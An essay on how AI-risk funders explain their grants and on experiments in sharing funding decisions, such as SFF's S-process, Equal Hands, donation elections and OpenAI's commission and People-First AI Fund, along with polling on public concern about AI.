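The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more about its evaluators' disagreements than about their reasons. Its 2025 announcement lists each recipient, the amount each group of evaluators recommended, and a purpose, which is nearly always "General support". An asterisk marks a grant that one evaluator wanted to disown publicly, and two asterisks mean at least two did. The fund also lets evaluators publish their own assessments, but three of the twelve evaluators stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their connections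 to applicants. Manifund, a platform where chosen individuals each make grants from a budget, avoids this problem by listing grants under the person who chose them.

The table compares a few entries with the elements of the Harbour Evals rationale.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to SeedAI | $1,610,178 | No reasons; the title is "General Support" |
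| Coefficient Giving to AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | A purpose (AI standards and risk management frameworks), but no case for the recipient |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | No reasons; the split between groups of evaluators |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | A sign of serious doubt (two asterisks), but not what the doubt was |
| Founders Pledge to EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | The problem and a case for the recipient |

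The SeedAI entry comes from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its list of AI grants in mid-2025. The AI Standards Lab text comes from a copy in Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab*. The smallest grant has the fullest explanation. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, says that researchers cannot compare AI test results because nobody records the testing conditions, and that the coalition has already built a data standard, which a government body has adopted. In its paragraph on the grant, Founders Pledge mentions no rejected alternative, doubt or forecast with a date.

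None of the five entries discloses a conflict of interest, although the field is small enough for conflicts to be common. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close ties to groups that benefit from its grants. It has rules for handling these ties, but a reader of the database can't tell which grants they affected.

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, publishes far more. Its grant pages typically contain the case for a grant, its staff's reservations, forecasts with probabilities and dates, and plans for following up. It also publishes the spreadsheets behind its estimates and a list of its mistakes and what it did about them.

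Holding an AI risk funder to all of this would be a little unfair. Karnofsky points out that GiveWell deliberately looks for grants it can justify with information that the public can see and verify. Trials support handing out malaria nets, whereas the 2019 grant for a student summer school that grew into MATS rested on a judgement about a few people and an idea. But a funder without trial evidence can still disclose a staff member's friendship with a grantee, write down a forecast or admit a mistake.

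### What it costs to explain a grant

Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy. But those posts made the case for a whole field, which a funder needs to do only occasionally. A rationale like the longer one for Harbour Evals might take five hours, much of it spent agreeing on what to include. At $100 an hour, this costs $500, or less than 0.1% of the grant.

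The burden is heavier for a fund that makes many small grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000. Five hours on each would have cost 1.3% of the money and taken more than 1,600 hours from managers who mostly had other jobs. So it makes sense to write more about larger grants. But the field has sometimes written less about them. Redwood's $10.7 million got two sentences, while the tuition grant of about $40,000 got its own write-up.

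Publication can also make staff less candid. People who know that a grantee will read their doubts tend to soften them, so "we worry that the director cannot keep staff" becomes "the organisation is growing fast". In *Information Sharing*, the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, says it aims to share information about its grants while keeping "zones of confidentiality for planning and deliberations". Some confidentiality is sensible, because a funder's staff need somewhere to voice half-formed suspicions. But the published account is misleading if it omits a doubt that was strong enough to reduce the grant or nearly stop it.

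Rejected applicants have more to lose from published reasons than grantees do. In a field with few funders, a public verdict that a researcher's plan is confused could lead other funders to reject their later applications. Astral Codex Ten is a blog that runs its own grant programme. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives 612 rejected applicants a joint explanation without naming anyone. The reasons include lack of money, conflicts of interest and ideas too hard to evaluate in depth. An applicant can't learn much from this, but a funder can add private feedback. It can also describe a rejected alternative without naming it, like the university group in the Harbour Evals example, although insiders will sometimes guess who it is.

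### Dangerous and sensitive details

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Suppose a funder pays a laboratory to find out whether an AI system can help a novice make a particular virus. The funder's full reasons would include why it suspects the system can, and publishing them, or perhaps even the grant's title, could point a malicious reader to the right system and virus.

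Policy work has a similar problem, because opponents who know what a grantee is planning can prepare for it. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees also lived in countries whose governments target people who run charities. Karnofsky adds that a funder may face harassment, or misreadings that damage its reputation. These are weaker grounds for secrecy. Every powerful institution wants to avoid being misread, and a funder could use the same argument to hide a grant that is merely embarrassing.

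**Delayed release** is the best remedy when publishing the reasons would be harmful only for a time. A funder can describe a security flaw once engineers have fixed it, and a lobbying plan once the vote is over. It should set the release date when it makes the grant, since otherwise it can keep finding reasons to wait. To prove later that it hasn't rewritten the document, it can publish a hash of it on the day of the grant. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word.

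**Redaction** suits details that may never become safe to publish. The funder might publish a grant's amount and purpose but not its method, or leave out the recipient's name, as Open Philanthropy has done for most individuals since 2023. Omissions can draw attention to dangerous grants if only those grants have them, so it helps to group several sensitive grants together. The funder should also publish how much it is withholding. Bergal and colleagues disclosed that 52 grantees had asked to be left out of their public report and had received $1.41 million, about 11% of the money recommended. Even the compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not know the total of Coefficient Giving's non-public AI grants. EA Funds plans to include private grants in its published totals.

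A **confidential audit** lets someone outside the funder question reasons that the public can't see. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, audited the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. It saw the reasoning behind a selection of grants and other internal documents (Giving What We Can, 2023), then decided to give the fund half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. The other half went to the Long-Term Future Fund after a similar evaluation (Giving What We Can, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, 2023).

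This comes closer to full accountability than anything else these funders have done, because the auditor could question them and withhold money. But it works only if they agree to take part and need the money. In 2026 both funds were closing, and Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that only one was available and ready, and it works on nuclear weapons policy. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from one couple, so a bad audit would lose it little money unless the couple took the audit seriously.

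An auditor who works for donors will also ask what donors want to know, mainly whether the fund does a lot of good per dollar. Longview Philanthropy explains its Frontier AI Fund to an even narrower audience. The fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, and *Frontier AI Fund* offers Longview's first report on those grants to people considering giving more than $100,000. These prospective donors can question Longview and keep their money if they dislike the answers, but other people who think the grants are harmful can't.

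### Whether publication changes decisions

GiveWell provides the clearest example of a funder changing its judgement because it had published its reasoning. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a small research group, examined GiveWell's published model of deworming, a cheap treatment that may raise children's later earnings. The model assumed that the gain in earnings would last throughout their working lives, but the institute pointed out that the gain seemed to shrink over time in the data. GiveWell accepted much of the criticism, expected it to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10–30%, and paid the institute a $20,000 prize. It also acknowledged that it would have recommended a few million dollars less for deworming if it had made the correction earlier.

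The institute needed access to the full model to find this flaw, which it could not have found in a two-sentence summary. GiveWell also had a strong motive to respond, since it depends on donors who follow its recommendations partly because it is open about its reasoning.

Comparable cases are hard to find among AI risk funders. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that explaining grants to a general audience had produced few helpful criticisms, and that most useful feedback came from people who knew the field well. This may be true, but it is weaker evidence against publication than it seems. By Karnofsky's own account, the public had received only a broad outline of the case for AI risk, so readers could not look for mistakes in the steps it left out. Also, in a small field, many experts are grantees or hope to be, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

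Publicity can also make decisions worse. Gersen and Stephenson (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, discuss cases in which citizens judge an official sensibly on incomplete information but still reward bad decisions. Suppose nine in ten odd-sounding grant proposals are bad, and a funder's staff can recognise the good one but readers can't. Readers will reasonably think less of the funder whenever it backs an odd-sounding proposal, so a funder that cares about its reputation will turn down the good one too.

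Concern about reputation already affects what grantmakers consider. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing lead writes that many of the most exciting grants created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. Over time, the lead began to factor the charity's constraints into what to consider. Much of the difficulty was legal, so it would have existed even if the fund had published nothing.

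A fuller rationale reduces the pressure to avoid odd grants, because readers learn why the staff think a grant is worth making even though it looks odd. Reporting results helps more. If a funder publishes forecasts for all its odd grants, then shows that about as many succeeded as it predicted, readers have a reason to trust it with the next one. This takes years, though, and a funder that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may think it can't wait.

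## What AI and effective altruist funders have tried

Effective altruists supply much of the money for work on AI risk, and since 2021 some of them have argued publicly that too few people control that money. Several experiments in sharing funding decisions have followed, mostly among donors and specialists. OpenAI has consulted far more people about its giving, though mainly about other effects of AI.

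### Whose money it is

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risks, threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. They argued that the field relied on an unusual picture of a good future, in which advanced technology lets enormous numbers of people live across space. Few people hold that view, though everyone faces the risks. They wanted researchers to study extinction without assuming this picture, and to open their judgements about acceptable risk to democratic scrutiny.

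Cremer also proposed a list of reforms for effective altruism, including that the movement should make its funding decisions collectively within five years. It would start by testing different methods with small pots of money in a "safe cause area". Other members went further after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and with it the fortune of one of the movement's biggest donors. In *Doing EA Better* (2023), a group calling itself ConcernedEAs repeated the five-year target, urged donors to put a large part of their wealth into trusts controlled by the movement's own bodies, and called for the big funders to split into smaller independent ones within three years.

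The best argument for these reforms is that when a few people choose most of the grants, their blind spots become the field's, and the researchers most likely to notice depend on them for their salaries. A larger group would know more and have less to fear. But this is an argument for including different kinds of people, and a vote among effective altruists might not do that. The 101 judges in Condorcet's theorem do better than one because they make their mistakes independently, so a hundred people who have read the same books and go to the same conferences add much less.

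*The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a reply from January 2023, argues that taking people's advice doesn't oblige a funder to give them control. Since donors can refuse, the reformers would have to persuade them or organise a boycott. A boycott would require dozens or perhaps hundreds of people to risk their jobs, and it would scare off new donors. The reply's main argument is that the leaders of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), having spent years on these questions, would choose better grants than a group of members picked by lottery. It does accept more community input at EA Funds, though, because that was a project of the movement's own charity.

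The reply's title answers a claim that the reformers didn't need to make. People can own their money and still have good reasons to let others help decide how to give it away. Money already in a foundation is also no longer the donor's to keep, because the law requires the foundation to use it for charity. The practical point, that the reforms depend on billionaires choosing to adopt them, is harder to answer.

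### Who would get a vote

Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, wrote in the comments that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but had given up on it because he couldn't see how to define the electorate. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started One Project, the funder of participatory giving. Rosenstein's group there had come to favour sortition, but Rosenstein thought a lottery would work well only among the people of a particular place or of the whole world.

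Anyone can join a movement to get at its money. If 1,000 members voted on how to spend $500 million a year, each vote would direct $500,000, so a $1,000 membership fee would hardly deter someone who wanted to fund a new museum wing. Moskovitz mentioned that outsiders had nearly taken over the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in San Francisco in 2015, and did not think that charging dues would be enough protection. A test of belief would keep out opportunists, but the movement would have to decide whether its members must care about shrimp, or about people in the distant future, before it could hold the vote meant to settle such questions. Moskovitz also suspected that voters would favour more popular causes.

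Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, doubted that a vote within effective altruism would be democratic. He said the usual moral arguments for democracy support giving control to a much wider public than the people who happen to have joined the movement. Another commenter similarly said that effective altruists have no better claim to decide who gets bed nets than the Kenyans who would sleep under them. Berger was more convinced by the argument that extra decision-makers would improve the choices, but he thought it supported regranting (giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants from) or forecasting tournaments.

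This is a good objection to calling such a vote democracy, but it is not a reason for a funder to leave decisions with an even smaller group. One commenter expected democratic institutions to have worse flaws than the existing ones but still wanted to try them alongside, because they might fund important work that the existing ones miss. That is close to Cremer's original plan for small pots, and most of the objections hardly apply to it. If a hostile group took over a $50,000 pot, the funder would lose little money and could learn from the failure.

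Moskovitz said his interest in sharing the decisions was "quite selfish", because he disliked the responsibility, even though he left most of them to Open Philanthropy. He suggested an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy would keep the formal power but have strong reasons to follow the board's findings. The board would not choose grants, but it would help with one of the reformers' more serious worries, that people who criticise a funder may lose their grants.

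### Equal Hands

Some proposals give members a say on causes and leave the grants to professionals. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a user called huw suggested that a community vote should divide a common fund between causes, and that accountable fund managers should then find the best way to pursue each one. The user argued that most people are surer of the results they want than of how to get them. In most community grant panels, by contrast, the funder chooses the cause and the panel picks the grants.

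Critics replied that people would join the movement only to win money for American cancer research or opera. huw answered that someone who sincerely thinks opera is the highest good isn't making a mistake that others are entitled to correct, but conceded that an early version would probably limit voters to causes that reduce suffering. Another reader worried that voters short of time would stick to familiar causes, and preferred that they elect assessors who were free to fund unusual ideas.

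In Equal Hands, a six-month trial in 2024, members pledged a monthly gift and voted on how to divide the total between animal welfare, global catastrophic risks, global health, climate change and building up the movement. Abraham Rowe ran the trial as a volunteer. Each member had one vote, whatever the size of the gift. Members were told how much to give to which cause, chose from a list of charities and funds, donated directly and sent in their receipts, so the pledges were never pooled in one account. If someone failed to pay, a founding donor covered the gap, up to $500 a month.

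Suppose three members give $10, $50 and $240, and each votes for a single cause. (The real minimum was $25.) The total is $300, so each vote directs $100.

| Gift | Cause | Weighted by money | Equal votes | Weighted by square root of gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Global health | $10 | $100 | $37 |
| $50 | Animal welfare | $50 | $100 | $82 |
| $240 | Catastrophic risks | $240 | $100 | $181 |

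To reach the equal split, the largest donor gives $100 to catastrophic risks, $90 to global health and $50 to animal welfare. The other two give everything to their own causes. The last column shows a compromise that Equal Hands did not use, in which a gift 24 times as large has only about five times the weight.

Equal votes favour small donors, which may be why they are hard to sustain. If the largest donor leaves, the other two have $60 and each directs $30. The $50 donor now directs less than they gave and has a reason to leave too, after which the $10 donor directs only $10. Anyone who gives more than the average gives up control over some of their money, so the scheme depends on large donors who trust the group's judgement more than their own, or who think that wealth shouldn't buy influence. But a donor who wants other people's judgement can ask a few people whose abilities they know.

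On 2 November, with 13 days left to join the second monthly round, one donor had pledged $1,000 and nobody else had pledged anything. If ten people had then joined with the minimum gift, each vote would have directed about $114. The newcomers would have directed more than four times what they gave, and the first donor about a ninth of what they gave. The trial was open to anyone and the deadline was still two weeks away, so the low count is weak evidence of what members of the movement think of equal voting. It does suggest that few of them were eager to give money on those terms.

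The rule is also easy to cheat. If the $240 donor in the example splits the money among ten friends, who each give $24 and vote for catastrophic risks, that cause gets ten votes out of twelve and $250 of the $300. This is Moskovitz's worry on a small scale. A minimum gift limits how many extra votes a donor can buy, but it also keeps out the poorest members.

### Elections with other people's money

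Voters may be happier with equal votes when other people provide the money. In the EA Forum's donation elections, users add to a common fund and then vote on which charities should receive it. Voters rank the charities, and the organisers repeatedly eliminate the one with the fewest votes and transfer its votes to those voters' next choices until three remain. The three winners share the fund in proportion to their final votes. Voters must have opened their accounts before a cut-off date, so a charity can't win by getting its supporters to register during the election.

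Eliminating candidates favors charities that many voters rank fairly high. A small AI safety project that 5% of voters love and the rest have never heard of will be eliminated early, whereas a strictly proportional rule would give it 5% of the money. This matters to funders looking for neglected work, and it results from the counting rule as well as from voters' preferences.

In 2024 the grantmaking platform Manifund ran EA Community Choice, a $200,000 programme that gave members of the movement small sums to donate and added matching money through quadratic funding. Under quadratic funding, a project's share of the matching money depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A project with 100 gifts of $1 scores 100² = 10,000, while one with a single gift of $100 scores 10² = 100, though both have raised $100. Because the formula rewards broad support, it is even more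 vulnerable to people who split one gift among many names. In the discussion of huw's idea, one sceptic thought Manifund's eligibility rules were reasonable for a programme of this size that might not be repeated. The sceptic argued, however, that regular control of larger sums would attract people who joined only to vote, and that high barriers for newcomers would divide the movement into two classes.

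### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose grant recommendations go mainly to the donor Jaan Tallinn, uses specialists and avoids majority voting. In its method, called the S-process, each evaluator estimates how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation. These estimates form a curve, since the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $100,000 for a nicer office. Software gives each evaluator an imaginary budget and spends it a little at a time, always on the organisation where that evaluator sees the most value in the next dollar. The evaluators meet, argue and revise their curves, and the donor can decide how much weight to give each evaluator.

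For example, suppose two evaluators have $50,000 each to divide between a laboratory and a summer school. Priya thinks a dollar does 10 points of good at the laboratory and 5 at the school. Omar thinks it does 0 at the laboratory and 6 at the school. A funder who averaged their scores would give all $100,000 to the school, which averages 5.5 to the laboratory's 5. Under the S-process, Priya's $50,000 goes to the laboratory and Omar's goes to the school. If Priya thinks each dollar beyond the laboratory's first $30,000 would do only 4 points of good there, Priya's remaining $20,000 goes to the school.

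The laboratory would have lost under most of the scoring and voting rules that community panels use, because only one of its evaluators liked it. The S-process can fund a project because one evaluator is enthusiastic about it, which suits a search for neglected work. But it also lets one mistaken evaluator fund a harmful project, even if nine others correctly see that it would do harm. The others can publicly disown the grant, but only Tallinn can stop it.

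### Regranting and bets

Regranting doesn't even require discussion, since each of Manifund's regrantors can fund a project without convincing a committee. This is quick and draws on regrantors' knowledge of their own areas, but it also lets them fund their friends. Manifund names its regrantors, which only partly protects against this.

The FTX Future Fund ran the movement's largest trial of regranting in 2022, when it gave budgets to many regrantors. One commenter who replied to Moskovitz thought this had led to more experimental and ambitious grants than Open Philanthropy made. But FTX collapsed for reasons unrelated to regranting, and the fund's staff resigned before anyone had evaluated many of the grants, so the movement learned less from the trial than it might have.

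The same commenter proposed letting outsiders bet against a funder. Someone who thought that Open Philanthropy had wasted $8 million on a forecasting project could bet that an outside reviewer would agree, and Open Philanthropy would have to pay if it lost. Donors could also bet against each other, with something like $200 million going to the winner's grantmaking. Brigading is less of a problem with bets, because anyone who wants more influence has to risk more money. Bets would also penalise a funder that turned out to be wrong, which written rationales don't do. But they favour people with money to lose, and many grants have no result that both sides would accept as settling the bet. Another commenter strongly disagreed that betting was useful for this purpose.

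None of these methods makes a funder answer to the people its grants affect. Equal Hands moved influence from richer donors to poorer ones, and the donation elections give it to people who use a particular website. The S-process and regranting spread it among specialists whom a donor or platform has picked. A nurse in Lagos who might die in an AI catastrophe has no more say than before. These methods may well improve the grants through better judgement, but critics who object that the wrong people hold power over public problems can fairly say that little has changed.

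### What OpenAI's commission heard

OpenAI consulted a much wider group. In April 2025 it convened a five-member commission, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on the future giving of its nonprofit parent. Over three months, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations working on labour, business, faith, education, health, youth, civil rights and economic opportunity. It estimated that the organisations represented over 7 million Americans. The commission arranged the meetings itself, and OpenAI gave it access to senior researchers.

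The consultation's large size did not make it representative. Organisers did not choose participants by lottery, and they held many of the listening sessions in California. Seven million people are about 2% of the American population and less than a thousandth of "all of humanity", which OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit. The commission acknowledged that it had begun where its members had the strongest ties. It also reported that some communities were sceptical of the process because they had seen many earlier consultations change nothing.

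The report lists ten strategic priorities, including local organising, workers' economic power, the arts, AI literacy and the environment. Safety is seventh, though the report doesn't present the list as ranked. For safety, the commission recommended independent research and adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to make an AI system misbehave. Both would also be useful against catastrophic risks, but the report mainly describes dangers to individuals, institutions and democracy. Its example is a testing centre run by civil society groups. The ten priorities can't be used to judge how much the public cares about an AI catastrophe, because OpenAI had asked how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues" and the commission mostly approached groups that work on other problems.

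The commission proposed regional hubs that would help set funding priorities, and term limits for staff who make grants. It wanted people to be able to trace how their advice had changed the nonprofit's behaviour, or learn why it hadn't, which is close to a comply-or-explain rule. It also recommended that an independent report card a year later check, among other things, whether community governance existed "as a structure with consequence".

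### What the OpenAI Foundation did with the advice

In a short statement, OpenAI's board thanked the commission for its "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but didn't accept or reject any recommendation. That month, OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, which became the People-First AI Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) credits the fund to the commission's recommendation, so the consultation led to spending that might not otherwise have happened.

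The fund followed much of the commission's advice on what to support. It invited proposals on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, all prominent in the commission's report, and let recipients spend the money however they liked. It opened in September and announced its first grants in December. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly 3,000 organisations applied and 208 of them shared $40.5 million. About 7% of applicants therefore received a grant, and the average grant was roughly $195,000.

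However, the foundation's board made the final choices after outside advisers reviewed the applications, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* describes the advisers as external experts in a multi-stage review. The board also directed the remaining $9.5 million, most of which went to health organisations, including one that helps patients get hospital bills forgiven.

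The board was also closely tied to the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of OpenAI's profit-making arm. Only one director served the foundation alone until September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second. His appointment met a condition of OpenAI's agreement with the California attorney general about six weeks before the deadline. That agreement did more to change who controls the foundation than the commission's hearing from 500 people did, because the attorney general could enforce it.

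The OpenAI Foundation's first grants went to a very mixed group. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, after proposing to look into an app that would link a conductor's comments to the right moment in a rehearsal recording. Larks (2025), in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, complained on the EA Forum that the only visible criterion was spreading the money across as many politicians' constituencies as possible. Other readers called the grants a marketing expense, or said that health charities in poor countries would have done 10 to 1,000 times as much good. These critics had no evidence about the foundation's motives, and one reader pointed out that only American organisations could apply. A fund that takes "community-based" seriously will also look scattered to people who compare grants by the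 good they do per dollar.

Criticism of its eligibility rules is fairer. Applicants needed a budget between $500,000 and $10 million, which ruled out most American nonprofits. The rule makes sense for a foundation that wants to check thousands of applications in a few weeks. But the commission had spoken of grassroots networks, and the smallest grassroots groups could not apply.

In 2026 the fund gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant rose to about $307,000, and the themes were now community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Recipients include a legal aid office in Bakersfield that is testing AI for taking on new clients, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. The 2026 rules also admitted some community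 foundations and other organisations that pass money on to smaller groups. These can choose local projects by their own methods, provided the projects fit the foundation's themes, so some decisions may be made closer to the people affected.

None of the fund is for preventing catastrophes, which the OpenAI Foundation pays for through its AI resilience programme. Zaremba traces the programme to the early OpenAI team, which had thought that making AI go well depended mainly on technical alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) but now considers alignment only part of the task. Zaremba's account doesn't mention the commission. The programme's plans include support for independent institutions that evaluate models, as the commission had recommended, but this is poor evidence of the commission's influence because safety researchers had asked for such institutions for years.

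The consultation also affected only a small share of the money. The fund's $50 million for 2026 is at most 5% of the $1 billion or more that the foundation promised to spend over the year. A newer programme could increase that share. In August 2026 Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, promised "shared decision-making" with trusted organisations in the most affected communities, and said that the people closest to a problem should decide which problems are worth solving. The programme's first commitment was $100 million to a coalition of health organisations, which will first try to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states. But OpenAI's staff had chosen this problem at least a year before the programme promised to share such choices. The commission's July 2025 report mentions that they were working with a health system on care for patients with the disease. Hepatitis C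 may still be an excellent choice, since most Americans who have it go untreated although a cure exists.

### Humanity AI

Other American foundations have started from the public's concerns without an AI company's money. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including the MacArthur Foundation, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $500 million over five years. It works on democracy, education, culture and the humanities, labour and the economy, and security. In September 2026 it opened a $10 million call for community-led work on AI, 2% of the planned total.

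"Community-led" describes who runs the funded projects, but a foundation's staff can still choose all of them. A tenants' group might win a grant to investigate the software that screens its members for housing and design the whole study itself, yet have no say in which other groups get money. For a funder of work on catastrophic risk, the coalition's themes matter as much as its procedures. Four of the five themes concern things that AI is already changing, such as jobs and schools, so a group worried about losing control of a future AI system would fit most easily under security.

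## Whether public input would move money away from catastrophic risks

Hardly any of these experiments gave outsiders control of money meant for preventing catastrophes. Many effective altruists expect that outsiders would spend it on something else. In an EA Forum argument about Cremer and Kemp's paper, one commenter who defended the paper against another critic still thought that democratic methods of choosing grants were "fundamentally incompatible with finding neglected causes". The commenter also expected them to rule out hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many long shots and relies on a few big successes to make up for the failures.

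The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. Catastrophic risks are neglected because most people rank them low.
2. People who share control of a fund will spend it on what they rank high.
3. So if a funder of neglected risks shares control, money will move away from them.

Public input causes dilution if it moves money away from catastrophic risks. Dilution is a reason for the funder to keep control only if the money would have done more good spent on those risks, which the funders believe and some of their critics deny.

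### Worry about AI and willingness to put it first

Most Americans worry about AI, including its most extreme dangers. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports this alongside five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and all found more people negative than positive. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be very wrong.

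The Quinnipiac result is weaker evidence than Roser suggests that most Americans believe AI could threaten human survival, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely, and the question asked only whether AI "could potentially" be such a threat. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* used firmer wording and found that 41% were concerned that a technology will end the human race, with only 14% very concerned. That question covered every technology, which might be expected to raise the figure. More than twice as many (84%) worried about technology's effect on misinformation.

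General concern also has not kept rising as AI has improved. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Far fewer people put AI first. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy led with 29%, and fewer than 4% named AI. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 6% put AI among their top two issues. The highest figure, 35%, comes from an October AP-NORC poll that let people choose many issues, in which 85% chose the economy and 64% the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns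 Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

Jain's poll also measured worry and priority in the same people. Of the 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues. About 2% therefore thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to how people ranked AI.

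Jain goes too far in the title by saying these voters "don't care". A voter who fears AI may not see a candidate worth choosing on the issue. Daniller and colleagues asked which party people agreed with on twelve issues, and AI was the only one on which a majority (51%) agreed with neither. Election polls also measure what people want from politicians, whereas someone helping to run a fund has to decide how to spend the next charitable dollar. People can want Congress to lower prices and still see that a $10 million grant would not affect them.

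The first premise also assumes that money follows people's priorities, which often isn't true of protection that everyone shares. Someone who gives $100 to AI safety gets about one eight-billionth of the benefit, so even a frightened person has little selfish reason to give. Economists call this free riding, and it can leave a danger neglected even when nearly everyone wants somebody to deal with it. The polls fit this explanation fairly well. About eight in ten adults want the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of people supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes. Deciding together is the usual remedy for free riding, because each member of an assembly votes on the whole budget instead of on a private gift.

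A cause that the public ranks low could still gain if the public controlled enough money. Americans give roughly $600 billion a year to charity. If assemblies divided all of it and put only 1% into preventing AI catastrophes, the field would get about $6 billion, several times what Coefficient Giving is on course to commit to AI in 2026. But a specialist fund already spends everything on its mission, so participants can only keep that share or lower it, however worried they are.

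### What people ask for after hearing evidence

Polls mostly record what people think before anyone has explained the subject to them, but the second premise is about people who have heard evidence and then have to divide up money. Organisers have brought people together to deliberate on AI, but the three events below were about questions other than how to divide money.

The most recent of the three was a one-day event at the University of Edinburgh, where 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public discussed Scottish and British plans for AI with help from experts. The participants were stakeholders, so most had a professional interest in the subject. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, they recommended steady investment in AI skills, longer-term infrastructure planning,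 a public-benefit test for companies that want health service data, and a standing citizens' assembly on AI. None of the recommendations the university describes concerns a catastrophe.

In November 2023, during the week of the first international summit on AI safety, Connected by Data asked eleven members of the public to follow talks and debates outside the summit. They called for training for workers, a lasting role for citizens and a global body to govern AI. Such a body could well reduce catastrophic risks, but the proposal is a request to governments and doesn't show how the panel would have spent a grant budget.

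A month earlier, Meta and Stanford University had run a much larger exercise with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. But Meta wanted to know how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem, so the participants had no reason to discuss extinction.

A funder can't learn from these events what share of its money informed citizens would keep on catastrophic risks, because nobody asked the participants to choose. The same goes for the Good Council, which met to discuss inequality in Austria, and for OpenAI's commission, which mostly consulted groups working on other problems.

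Participants can keep every dollar in AI and still move money away from catastrophic risks. A funder could easily miss this shift, because a charity that retrains office workers and a laboratory that tests AI systems for sabotage would both appear as AI grants in a database. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting the workforce as to want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A panel with the same priorities might split an AI budget evenly between these two goals.

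The outcome depends largely on the question participants are asked. One commenter on Cremer and Kemp's paper expected that an assembly with a free choice would dramatically cut funding for AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The commenter thought an assembly with the express goal of protecting the long-term future would decide differently, but considered it undemocratic to set the goal in advance. Someone else replied that every assembly needs a question to start from, as earlier ones on climate and abortion had. If the question limits participants to catastrophic risks, the second premise is much weaker, but participants can't tell the funder that it has chosen the wrong cause.

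The same commenter also suggested, as a thought experiment, letting an assembly divide Open Philanthropy's existential risk budget after hearing from the organisation's programme officers. The commenter argued that strong reasons for an unusual priority ought to convince a random group of people who hear them. If they don't, something must be wrong with the people, the explanation or the reasons, and the commenter didn't think it would be the people.

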